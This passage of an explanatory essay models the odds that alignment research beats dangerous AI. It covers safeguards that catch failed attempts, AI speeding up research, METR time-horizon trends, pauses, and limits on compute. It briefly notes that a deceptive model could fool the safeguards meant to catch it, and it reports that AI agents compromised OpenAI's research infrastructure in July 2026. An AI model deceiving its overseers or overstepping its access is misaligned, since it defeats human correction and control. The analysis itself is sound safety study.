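Researchers could improve their chances by planning for failed attempts. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making it a top priority to catch and fix misalignment in early AGI systems, so that developers can recover after building or even releasing a misaligned model. Suppose each attempt to align a system has a 50% chance of success, and safeguards catch a share *c* of the failures in time to try again. The overall chance of success is then *P* = 0.5 + 0.5*cP*, so *P* = 0.5/(1 − 0.5*c*).

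- If the safeguards catch nothing, the chance stays at 50%.
- If they catch half of the failures, it is 67%.
- If they catch 90%, it is 91%.

This looks like a large gain without any improvement in the alignment method itself, but it depends on safeguards still being able to catch failures as systems improve. A system that deceives its developers about its goals may also deceive the safeguards, and *c* would then be lowest when it matters most.

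### AI assistance on both sides of the race

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI systems already speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which raises *d*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The Rundown AI also gives figures from OpenAI for the research tasks that OpenAI staff hand to AI agents. A task counts as a success if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in.

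| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Staff may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do, so the agents themselves may have improved by less than this.

METR's time horizon has also grown quickly. Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, a pace that *METR Time Horizons* had forecast would slow in 2026 or 2027. If the pace continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year for one person, around autumn 2028. If it instead doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, it would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030.

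Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research is messier than these tests. At an 80% success rate, the tasks agents handle inside OpenAI are 33 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's measure imply. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's pace agents would be only 18 months behind. But Naam finds the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay and a lower *d*.

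A shortage of computing power could also hold *d* down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into this limit, so Davidson rules out the strongest claims that a shortage will stop the loop. Weaker claims remain plausible, because faster researchers still need computers for their experiments.

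The same assistance could raise *h*. OpenAI says it is automating research partly because an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith also urges people to try extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem. But OpenAI writes that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

The table starts from an *h* of 0.01 and a *d* of 0.1. The last column gives the average time until either a solution or dangerous AI arrives.

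| Effect of AI assistance | Chance that the solution comes first | Average time until one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9.1 years |
| Both rates double | 9% | 4.5 years |
| *h* rises by half, *d* doubles | 7% | 4.7 years |
| *h* triples, *d* doubles | 13% | 4.3 years |

Doubling both rates leaves the chance of success unchanged, because only their ratio matters. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled the speed of its alignment research while the chance of success stayed the same or fell. Since alignment results are harder to check than most capability results, *h* may well rise by less than *d*. Governments would also have half as long to respond, and they probably won't make laws and treaties twice as fast.

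OpenAI's records suggest that the need for human planning and judgement may limit both rates. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. As agents take over other work, researchers will spend more of their time on work that needs human judgement. If alignment needs more of this judgement than capabilities research does, these limits will slow *h* more than *d*.

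### Slowing down to gain time

Halving *d* has the same effect on the race as doubling *h*. With *h* at 0.01 and *d* at 0.1, either change raises the chance that the solution comes first from 9% to 17%. Slowing AI development helps as long as it lowers *d* by a larger proportion than *h*. If it halved *d* but also cut *h* by a fifth, because alignment researchers had weaker models to study and help them, the chance would still rise to 14%.

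A temporary pause is less powerful. During a complete pause of *T* years, *d* is zero and alignment research continues. Dangerous AI can come first only if researchers fail throughout the pause and then lose the race that follows, so the chance that the solution comes first is

1 − e^(−*hT*) × *d*/(*h* + *d*)

| Length of pause | *h* = 0.01, *d* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.1, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 50% |
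| Two weeks | 9.1% | 50.2% |
| One year | 10% | 55% |
| Ten years | 18% | 82% |

A pause helps more when alignment research is productive. If *h* is as low as it is for famous conjectures, even a ten-year pause leaves the odds poor. The benefit is also easy to lose. Suppose companies spend a one-year pause collecting chips and ideas, and *d* is a fifth higher afterwards. With *h* at 0.1, the chance of success is then just under 51% instead of 55%, which removes nearly all of the pause's benefit.

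The pauses so far have been short and partial. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to experiments meant to test safety and security improvements. The pause therefore moved some resources towards safety, although securing a research environment is only a small part of alignment.

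Later events were more discouraging for anyone hoping to lower *d*. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one model hardly slows a company that can train another, so a limit would have to cover the substitutes too, or the total computing power available for training.

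It would also have to cover competitors. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and three companies each contribute a third of it. If one of them stops for good, *d* falls to 0.067 and, with *h* at 0.01, the chance that the solution comes first rises only from 9% to 13%. The other two might also speed up with one fewer rival. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules could lower *d* more than one company's restraint would, because they would also bind companies that don't want to slow down.
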